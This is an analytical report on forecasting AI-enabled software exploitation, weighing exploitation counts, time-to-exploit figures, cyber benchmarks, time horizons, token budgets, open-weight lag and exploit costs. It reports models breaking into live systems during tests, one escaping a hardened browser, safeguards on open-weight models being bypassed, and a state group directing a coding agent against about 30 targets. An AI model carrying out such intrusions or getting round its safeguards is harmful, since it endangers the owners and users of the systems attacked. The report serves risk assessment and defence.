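The Zero Day Clock advises against this kind of division ("Two counts, never one ratio") because the number of CVEs grew partly through a change in who may issue them. When many more organizations can file records, the share of CVEs that attackers exploit falls even if attackers' behavior stays the same. One vendor can also lower the share. Microsoft's September 2026 release covered about 974 CVEs, of which attackers had exploited two, or about 0.2%, according to Veracode's *CISO Risk Intel Brief*. A few more releases like it would hold the overall share down whatever happened elsewhere.

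Timing also biases the 2026 share downward. More than a third of the CVEs in the 2026 figure were disclosed in July and August, so by the end of August attackers had had only weeks to use them. The 2025 figure covers a full year in which disclosures grew slowly. The 2026 share will probably rise as evidence comes in and could end up above the 2025 share.

The flat share still shows that attackers with AI agents did not suddenly begin exploiting a much larger fraction of the flaws vendors disclose. But there could have been a large change among the few flaws worth attacking, where Google's increase occurred.

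### Time to exploit

Time to exploit is the time from a vulnerability's disclosure, or its patch, to the first known exploitation, so it is negative for zero-days.

Mandiant's average time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports averages of 32 days in 2021 and 2022 and 5 days in 2023. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's yearly report on its investigations, takes the negative figure to mean that exploitation routinely happens before a patch comes out.

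The average mixes two things, how quickly attackers exploit flaws of each kind and how many of the flaws are zero-days. Suppose attackers always exploit zero-days 20 days before the patch and n-days 30 days after it. (Both figures are invented.) Google's rounded averages imply that zero-days were about 76% of exploited flaws in 2025 and 62% in 2026. The mean for 2025 would then be

0.24 × 30 − 0.76 × 20 = −8 days

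and the mean for 2026 would be

0.38 × 30 − 0.62 × 20 = −1 day.

In this example defenders seem to gain a week, although attackers were no slower with either kind of flaw and exploited far more n-days. The next edition of *M-Trends* could therefore report a less negative average for a year in which exploitation got worse. The mix of zero-days and n-days also contributed to the steep fall from 32 days to 5 in 2023, because zero-days outnumbered n-days by more than usual that year. Mandiant also found that attackers were exploiting n-days sooner.

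VulnCheck's median time from a CVE's publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The share of exploited flaws that took more than a year fell from about 36% to 30%, which pulled the median down. The share with evidence within a month of publication hardly changed, going from 38% to 39%, and the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. VulnCheck concludes that attackers seem to be getting faster, but these shares suggest that the mix of flaws changed instead. A surge in new CVEs would lower the median by itself, because more of the flaws available to attackers would be recent.

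For July to September, Rapid7 reported an average of three days from disclosure to exploitation, with 71% of exploitation starting within a week. This and VulnCheck's 80-day median can both be true because Rapid7 tracked newly exploited flaws of high severity, while VulnCheck includes plugins and flaws from many years back. CPO Magazine reported that attackers exploited 29% of 2023's n-days within a week, but comparing that with Rapid7's 71% would exaggerate any change because the older figure excludes zero-days and covers only 41 flaws.

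Some speed measures also depend on how fast defenders work. Rapid7 found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance in CISA's catalog fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5 days in 2025. Attackers may have become quicker, but the median would also fall if CISA processed its evidence sooner.

The Zero Day Clock needs careful reading for the same reason. Radware's figure of more than 80% zero-days comes from the project's data on exploitation dates. On the project's chart of catalog listings, only 134 of the 485 flaws from the first half of 2026, or 28%, were listed on or before the day their CVE was published. Catalogs list many flaws well after attacks begin, and the combined catalogs cover many more old flaws and plugins. A forecaster who used listing dates to measure how fast flaws are exploited would instead be measuring how fast catalogs list them.

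One of the project's charts shows how many flaws attackers exploited in the first 90 days after publication, which allows a fair comparison between older flaws and recent ones that have had less time to attract attacks. For flaws published in 2026, the rate so far is 398 per 10,000 for those with critical severity scores, 74 for high, 23 for medium and 8 for low. These rates are provisional because less than half of the 2026 data is in. But a fixed window like this, applied only to n-days, would measure speed better than any of the published averages.

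### Could something other than attackers' AI explain the rise?

Better detection could raise the count of exploited flaws even if attacks did not increase. Charrier and colleagues say that researchers recovered more complete chains of flaws in 2025 than before, and each additional flaw they recover from a chain adds one to the total. If detection had improved for all flaws, the number of exploited flaws with lower ratings should also have risen, but it stayed at 8.25 a month. Better detection could still explain part of the rise if analysts look hardest for attacks on the most dangerous flaws, which they probably do.

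A few vendors could also be responsible for the increase. Greig reports that many of the year's disclosures came from a handful of companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink. This explanation is weaker for exploited flaws. Google had counted 141 by August, about 56 more than if the 2025 rate had continued. Security devices and equipment at the edge of networks, which attackers have favored for years, made up 14% of the 141, or about 20 flaws. Even if all 20 were extra, they would account for little more than a third of the 56.

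Catalogs that date flaws by when they were listed can overstate exploitation in the current year, because investigators discover some older cases late. Late discovery has the opposite effect on Google's count, which covers only new flaws. Investigators have had much longer to find attacks from 2025 than attacks from the summer of 2026, so the true rise is probably somewhat larger than 1.67.

A rise in the number of flaws available to attack best explains the figures. Woollacott reports that disclosures of High Risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. The number of exploited flaws in that category also grew, as it would if attackers exploited the same share of flaws as before. AI could still be the underlying cause, since defenders' agents find some of these flaws. But attackers wouldn't then need their own AI, and a forecast based on their access to capable models would track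 the wrong cause.

Exploitation was also getting faster before capable agents existed. Mandiant's average time to exploitation fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop came by 2023, when language models could not yet do this work reliably. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The number of exploited flaws has jumped without agents too. Stone and Sadowski counted over 50% more zero-days in 2023 than in 2022, and Rapid7's count of exploited severe flaws rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025.

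Google suggests AI's help in turning patches into exploits as only a possible cause of the extra n-days. The data fit that explanation, since n-days rose and all the growth was in flaws that attackers can exploit reliably. But a larger supply of High Risk flaws would produce roughly the same pattern. Suppose a forecaster thinks a rise like this had a 60% chance if attackers had widely adopted AI for exploitation, and a 30% chance if they hadn't. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which would raise a 50% probability of wide adoption to 67%. The 60% and 30% are judgments, but with so many past jumps to explain, a ratio as high as 10 is hard to justify.

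A sharper test would measure the fraction of High Risk n-days that attackers exploit within 30 days of the patch. That fraction should rise if AI helps attackers turn patches into exploits, but stay about the same if they only have more flaws to choose from, even as the number exploited grows.

The nearest published figure is VulnCheck's count of flaws with evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication, and it does not fit well with Google's account of attackers rapidly exploiting n-days. VulnCheck counted about 200 such flaws in the first half of 2026, against 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. Google's extra seven a month would add about 42 over half a year. If attackers were exploiting most of those within weeks, VulnCheck's much broader list should have shown a clear increase. The extra exploitation may have come mostly in July and August, after VulnCheck's data ends, or attackers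 may have taken more than a month to exploit many of the flaws. VulnCheck's figures for the second half of 2026 should help show which explanation is right.

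## Reading benchmark trends

Counts of exploited flaws cover only past attacks, and evidence about a given year keeps arriving long after it ends. Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, measure capability, which is the first step toward harm. They can show that an agent writes working exploits before most attackers can use it. A forecaster therefore gets benchmark results early, but has to judge how much of the measured capability will be used in real attacks.

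### From puzzles to whole networks

The simplest cyber benchmarks come from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a purpose-built system to find a hidden string of text called the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, keeps a set of these puzzles at four difficulty levels. No model could solve the expert puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

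Other benchmarks use flaws from real software. CVE-Bench has 40 vulnerable web applications, which the agent has to exploit to do something forbidden, such as reading private files. CyberGym has 1,507 flaws. The agent gets a description of a flaw and has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched one. CyberGym has little room left to measure progress. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74%, and the research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), judged that the best models now score about as high as its flawed task descriptions allow.

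Published best scores go out of date quickly. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., February 2026) listed the best results as 28.9% on CyberGym and 12.5% on CVE-Bench. Three months earlier, OpenAI had reported 80% on its own version of CVE-Bench, twice its August 2025 score, as the researcher Sean Peters noted.

An attacker who can crash a program still has much to do before controlling it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests this remaining work with 898 tasks, which use flaws in ordinary programs, in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and in the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit that runs code with permissions it shouldn't have.

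Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, test whole intrusions. AISI's corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the network, and takes a human expert about 20 hours. Its other range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Irregular, which ran the test in which Gemini broke into real companies, has a similar set of ten scenarios, CyScenarioBench. Its hardest suite, FrontierCyber, sets 226 goals on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the newest scores on both Irregular suites, for a model that OpenAI released in September 2026.

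| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, flaws exploited out of 898 | 15 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 157 (Mythos Preview) |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 16 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 22 (Mythos Preview) |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 59% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
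| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Irregular's evasion tasks | 51% | 52% |

Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber tasks by how hard it expected them to be. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. How hard a task looks to experts seems only loosely related to how hard it is for an agent, so a forecaster can't assume that models will succeed at the easier levels before the harder ones.

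A model's score also depends on which tasks and exploits are counted. Mythos Preview's 157 exploits are 17% of the ExploitGym tasks. But the benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws can be exploited in this way. If 65% can be, Mythos Preview succeeded on 27% of the feasible tasks. Wang and colleagues also counted only exploits that used the assigned flaw, though an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. Mythos Preview reached the flag through some other flaw on another 69 tasks. Counting exploits of any flaw, GPT-5.5 is nearly level with Mythos Preview, because its total rises from 120 to 210 while Mythos Preview's rises to 226.

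The usual defenses were off in all those runs. When the researchers turned them on and repeated the 157 tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45, or 5% of the full set of 898. GPT-5.5's successes fell from 120 to 21. A low score may also result from a model stopping early. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 7 flaws, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and often stopped because it had classified a flaw as not exploitable.

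Results on the ranges changed within weeks. AISI's first version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed Cooling Tower. A later version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per version, the difference on The Last Ones could be due to chance. If both versions had a 45% chance of completing it on each attempt, a gap at least this large would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 have since come close to completing The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

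### How researchers estimate a cyber time horizon

Benchmarks saturate at different times and measure different things, which makes it hard to track progress over several years. A cyber time horizon puts every task on one scale, the time a human expert would take to complete it.

Researchers begin by giving each task an expert time. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. They then run a model several times on every task and record how often it succeeds. Success generally falls as tasks get longer, so they fit a falling curve to the results. A common form is

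p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the expert time, and k sets how sharply success falls off. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% horizon. Suppose h is 3.2 hours and k is 1. (The value of k is invented.) The model would succeed at 94% of 12-minute tasks, 80% of 48-minute tasks and 20% of tasks that take an expert 12.8 hours. Its 80% horizon would be 48 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, so a figure at one threshold can't be compared directly with a figure at the other.

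The last step is to plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

horizon after m months = starting horizon × 2^(m/D)

D is the doubling time. AISI calls this an imperfect model of past results and not a prediction.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organization, measured the 50% horizon on seven existing benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks, with times calibrated by ten professionals in offensive security. Clark quotes its results in *Import AI 452*. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months across models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. The best models of early 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, reached 3.1 and 3.2 hours. Both models were above both trends. The longer doubling time roughly matches the growth from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours seven years later, which is a factor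 of 360, or eight and a half doublings, one about every ten months.

AISI measures the 80% horizon and allows each attempt 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the November estimate implies growth by a factor of 2.8, and the February estimate a factor of 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

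When AISI left out each model in turn, its estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range is much narrower than the estimate's recent drop from 8 months to 4.7, which took only three months. The test shows that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, but not how the next few models will perform. Better support comes from a different field, where the nonprofit evaluator METR's results on software tasks imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months.

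The time horizon estimates for the newest models are also the least certain, because the test tasks are too short. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the data don't show at what task length its success rate would start to fall. AISI can say little more than that its horizon is long.

Combining figures from different studies can produce misleading trends. In mid-2025, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) estimated a 50% horizon of six minutes and a doubling time of about five months. Lyptus's figure of 3.2 hours, about eight months later, would imply five doublings since then, or one every seven weeks. But Peters gave each model one try per task and relied heavily on AI to estimate how long the tasks take humans. The Lyptus study, which grew out of his, changed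 both the tasks and the human times, so most of the apparent jump probably comes from differences in measurement.

### A year ahead, on two fits

Starting from Lyptus's 3.2 hours, the two doubling times give these horizons after 12 months:

3.2 × 2^(12/9.8) ≈ 7.5 hours

3.2 × 2^(12/5.7) ≈ 13.8 hours

The two fits' forecasts move further apart over time. A 50% horizon of 40 hours, a working week, is 3.6 doublings away. The slower fit reaches it about 36 months after early 2026, around the start of 2029, and the faster fit about 21 months after, in late 2027. For a forecast of a year or two, the faster, more recent fit deserves more weight, because models have kept exceeding the slower fit, which covers a longer period. Forecasts based on either fit during 2026 would probably have been too low.

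The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how long a horizon agents would need to change exploitation. An expert might need an afternoon to turn one patch into an exploit and a month for another. Agents can do more of these jobs as their horizon grows, but there is no particular number of hours at which attackers start behaving differently. Extrapolation can estimate when agents will reach a 40-hour horizon, but it can't answer any of the four questions about 2027.

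### What a larger token budget does to the trend

Evaluators limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, partly to save money, but attackers can set their own limit. When Lyptus raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from 2 million tokens to 10 million, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That is 1.76 doublings, or about ten months of progress at 5.7 months per doubling.

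AISI found an even larger effect in mid-2026. Its latest estimates, in *More compute, more capability*, put the frontier 80% horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the doubling time were 4.7 months at the smaller budget, for example, it would be 2.9 months at the larger one.

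The trend steepens because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and newer models have begun to solve these. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and likewise finds that fixed limits can increasingly understate what newer models can do.

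The extra tokens are cheap. In tests run with Irregular, AISI paid an average of about $10 for an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, and always less than $60, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of a little over 5 points for each of the 4.6 doublings.

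The useful figure for attackers is cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. An agent that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time costs $200 per success. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, had agents build more than 40 exploits across six scenarios and concluded that the number of tokens a group can process will soon limit its attacks more than the number of hackers it employs. This conclusion applies well to exploit writing, where an agent can test an exploit privately until it works, but less well to intrusions, where every failed attempt on a real network risks detection.

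Time horizons measured with different budgets belong on separate curves. The larger budget is more realistic for a forecast about attackers, at least while an attempt costs tens of dollars.

### Better at exploiting, perhaps not much better at finding

In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index to find out whether Mythos Preview was as large an advance as Anthropic had said. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had called the two models equal, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly because they used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

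Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Published flaws rated high or critical at 21 notable organizations exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May, right after those firms got access. But the program that gave it to them came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Older models might have found as many flaws with as much money behind them. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. (Recognizing a flaw can be a lot easier than finding it in a large program.)

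The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found the flaws that could be found. It might equally mean that curl has few flaws left, which would make it a poor test for comparing models. Epoch AI thinks the practical gain was mostly fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity, which save human reviewers time.

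Tests since then suggest that models have also become better at finding vulnerabilities. During FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. But FrontierCyber tests finding and exploiting together, so its scores don't measure either skill separately.

Better exploit writing helps attackers most with n-days, which are flaws that someone else has already found. N-days account for much of the growth in Google's count for 2026. Better flaw finding would add zero-days, but it also helps defenders, who can search their own code before they release it. Epoch AI's evidence therefore favors forecasting more and faster n-day exploitation over forecasting many more zero-days.

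### How tests differ from attacks

AISI's ranges have no defenders, little security software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The agent also starts inside the network. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks after someone has gained access. Irregular's evasion tasks come closest to testing whether an agent can stay hidden, and GPT-6 Astra did no better on them than the model before it. If the tasks resemble real monitoring, agents could get much better at breaking in while defenders continue to catch them about as often.

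On most benchmarks, the agent also knows there is a flaw to find. A real attacker may spend days on a system with no usable flaw and has to decide when to give up. FrontierCyber is closer to this situation, so its 86 successes in 226 tasks are better evidence than a perfect score on older flaws.

Perfect scores may partly reflect memorization. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it worried that the model had seen the material in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, and Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, puts Astra's score on the new test at 39%. The drop from 100% may exaggerate the effect of memorization, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress and the 39% may count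 only complete exploits.

Assessments of the same model can also seem to disagree. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI reported that in tests led by its experts, the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. The two may have meant different things by "hardened", or the experts' choice of targets and tools may have helped the model. Irregular's result is more useful for forecasting what agents will do without skilled human help.

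Many real targets, however, are weaker than the ones in tests. Zhuo and colleagues point to small web services, embedded devices and barely maintained programs that attackers used to ignore because each needed too much manual work. They argue that an agent doesn't have to be an expert hacker, because a low success rate can still be profitable if each attempt costs almost nothing. If an agent attacks 10,000 targets at $10 each and succeeds against 1% of them, it has 100 victims at a cost of $1,000 per victim.

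That arithmetic holds only if attackers lose nothing but tokens when an attempt fails. When defenders notice them, attackers also lose servers, stolen accounts and sometimes the exploit itself. Failures can also share a cause. If all 10,000 targets run software that blocks the same step, there may be zero victims instead of 100. The reply is still convincing for the many neglected systems that nobody watches. For banks and large cloud providers, results from a range without defenders are much weaker evidence.

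The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were running ExploitGym at the time, so the skills it tests can carry over to live systems. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often they would.

### How much weight, and how much warning

Exploitation has grown much more slowly than the horizon. Google's monthly count of exploited flaws grew by a factor of 1.67 between 2025 and the first eight months of 2026. The midpoints of those periods are ten months apart, and a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows by a factor of 4.4 in that time. VulnCheck's broader list grew by a factor of only 1.10 from one half-year to the next. Nothing in the record suggests that exploitation doubles when the horizon does.

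Continued growth in the horizon is also weak evidence that exploitation will change materially, because nearly everyone expects the growth either way. A stall would be stronger evidence against such a change. Suppose we judge that growth has a 90% chance of continuing through 2027 if exploitation is going to change materially, and a 75% chance if it isn't. Continued growth then has a likelihood ratio of 90/75, or 1.2, which raises a 50% forecast to 55%. A stall has a ratio of 10/25, or 0.4, which lowers the same forecast to 29%.

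Larger updates would be justified by other results, such as success on a range with active defenders, a clear rise on evasion tasks, or a high score on ExploitGym with the usual defenses switched on. Each would remove a reason to doubt that test results carry over to real attacks.

How much warning benchmarks give depends on the attacker, and they may give almost none for groups that can use a commercial model. Peters measured a six-minute horizon in June 2025, and in November Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code tool against roughly 30 targets. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers evidently did not need an agent with a long horizon, since people can divide an attack into short tasks and direct the agent from one to the next.

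Attackers who depend on open-weight models wait longer for new capabilities because these models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, according to AISI. If criminals then need two to nine months to build a new model into their tools, and investigators need another month or two to notice, the total delay is 7 to 18 months. Only the open-weight lag was measured. The other two figures are assumptions and could be too low, since attackers in older records took as long as 600 days to replace their tools.

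On these figures, the ability that Mythos Preview showed in April 2026 should become visible in exploitation counts between November 2026 and October 2027. Agents' current abilities therefore matter more to a forecast about 2027 than where the horizon will be a year from now. If exploitation of n-days is still flat in late 2027, either the lead time is much longer than estimated here or a shortage of exploits never held most attackers back.

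## Estimating when attackers get the capability

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could build sophisticated exploits on its own, and gave only selected organizations access to the model. The capability therefore existed by April, but hardly any attackers could have used it that month. Before a capability shown in tests leads to attacks, attackers have to get a model that good, know how to direct it, pay for its attempts, and prefer it to methods that already work.

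These delays differ between attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by their technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and available time. Zhang wants developers to state which attacker they mean before they test a model. Forecasters should also state which attacker they mean, because a spy agency and a two-person gang can get the same capability a year apart.

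### Restrictions on the strongest models

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because it expected other models to catch up and wanted to give defenders a head start. The organizations with access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Days later, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones. It restored them on July 1.

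Restricting a model only delays attackers, and the length of the delay depends mostly on how far open-weight models are behind. Fasano and colleagues date the arrival of a similarly capable open-weight model to about five months after Mythos Preview, and defenders used those months. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in arguing on June 26 that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot.

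### The open-weight lag

To measure the lag, researchers take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that scored about as high, and count the months between the two releases.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

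Later measurements gave similar figures. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) assessed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI performed about as well as a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. Moonshot had published the weights in November, so the lag was about five months.

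Open models lag closed models by less in general ability than in hacking. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured the general lag across many kinds of task, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it at 93 days on December 3. A forecaster who used these figures for hacking could predict that attackers will get a capability months before they actually do.

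Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi K3, Moonshot's model from July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so most attackers would have to rent powerful servers or use a hosting company that could cut them off. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. An attacker who wants to run the model on a home computer may therefore have to wait closer to twelve months.

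Safeguards add little to the delay once the weights are public. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. This finding comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but others report similar results for open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks.

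### Why the lag depends on the task

In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on the 41 browser-engine flaws in ExploitBench. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model did not achieve code execution, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models achieved it on 20 on average. (The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have got less from them.)

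The overall scores made the gap look smaller. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the top US models. ExploitBench gives partial credit for steps such as reproducing a crash, so Kimi K3 could earn two-fifths of the leaders' score without finishing a single exploit, which is what an attacker needs. Its zero successes in 41 tasks leave some uncertainty about its true success rate, since a model that succeeds 7% of the time would fail all 41 about one time in twenty.

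Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. So in July, open-weight models could already help someone attack weakly defended company networks, but they offered little to someone who needed a browser exploit.

Developers' training choices also affect the lag. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practice finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model then beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but trailed both on ExploitBench. On CyberGym alone, there was therefore no lag. The Decoder suggests that distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. If closed models refuse most requests for exploits, developers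 have few such answers to train on.

Such gaps can close within months. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws. Three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81%, even though Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from its training data. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%.

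### How much skill an attacker still needs

RAND, a US research organization, has used the same hacking challenges in two studies. In the earlier one, novices and more technical people, some with a cybersecurity background, had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. AI help did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

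In the second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, an agent running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Their simple prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only to deal with stalled processes. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

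The two results are compatible because a chatbot gives advice that a person has to understand and carry out, while an agent does the work itself. The agents also used newer models, so the studies can't show how much of the change came from using agents. A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that chatbots gave no help, because a trial can be too small to detect a moderate effect.

The second study had no new human participants, so RAND is inferring that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. The inference is strong because the prompts required no expertise. One of the reported costs may be too low, because RAND saw an agent save time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

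For these challenges, the skill barrier fell within about eight months. But the targets were passive, and neither study tested choosing victims, avoiding detection or turning access into money.

### What a working exploit costs

Mozilla's fixes for Firefox flaws become public before the updates reach users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 access to such fixes. For each of six recent Firefox releases, the model built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who loaded a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, which is the best current figure for a hard, realistic target.

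The six successes were not independent. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report on the test, says that each attack also relied on the same unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered every time. Mozilla fixed that flaw on October 27, so an attack on the next release could cost more. The report puts the development time at 12 to 48 hours and adds that the researchers spent about $100,000 on Chrome without success.

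| Task | Model | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short AISI task that the model solves every time | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 per success |
| The same kind of task | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 per success |
| Taking over a simulated company network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about $42 per success |
| Firefox exploit | GLM-5.3 | about $1,000 per success |
| Chrome exploit | GLM-5.3 | no success for about $100,000 |

The network figure is AISI's, as reported by Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

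The Chrome result gives a rough lower limit on the average cost of an exploit. If successes come at random at a steady rate per dollar, the chance of spending $100,000 without one is e^(−100,000/c), where c is that average cost. The chance falls below 5% when c is less than about $33,000. So a Chrome exploit built with this model probably costs at least 30 times as much as a Firefox one, and the model may be unable to build one at any price.

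$1,000 is a small expense for organized criminals, so cost is unlikely to delay them much on targets like Firefox. But the figures cover only computing, and attackers also pay for servers and people. A browser exploit made from a public fix also loses most of its value once users update.

### Groups that need not wait, and criminals in no hurry

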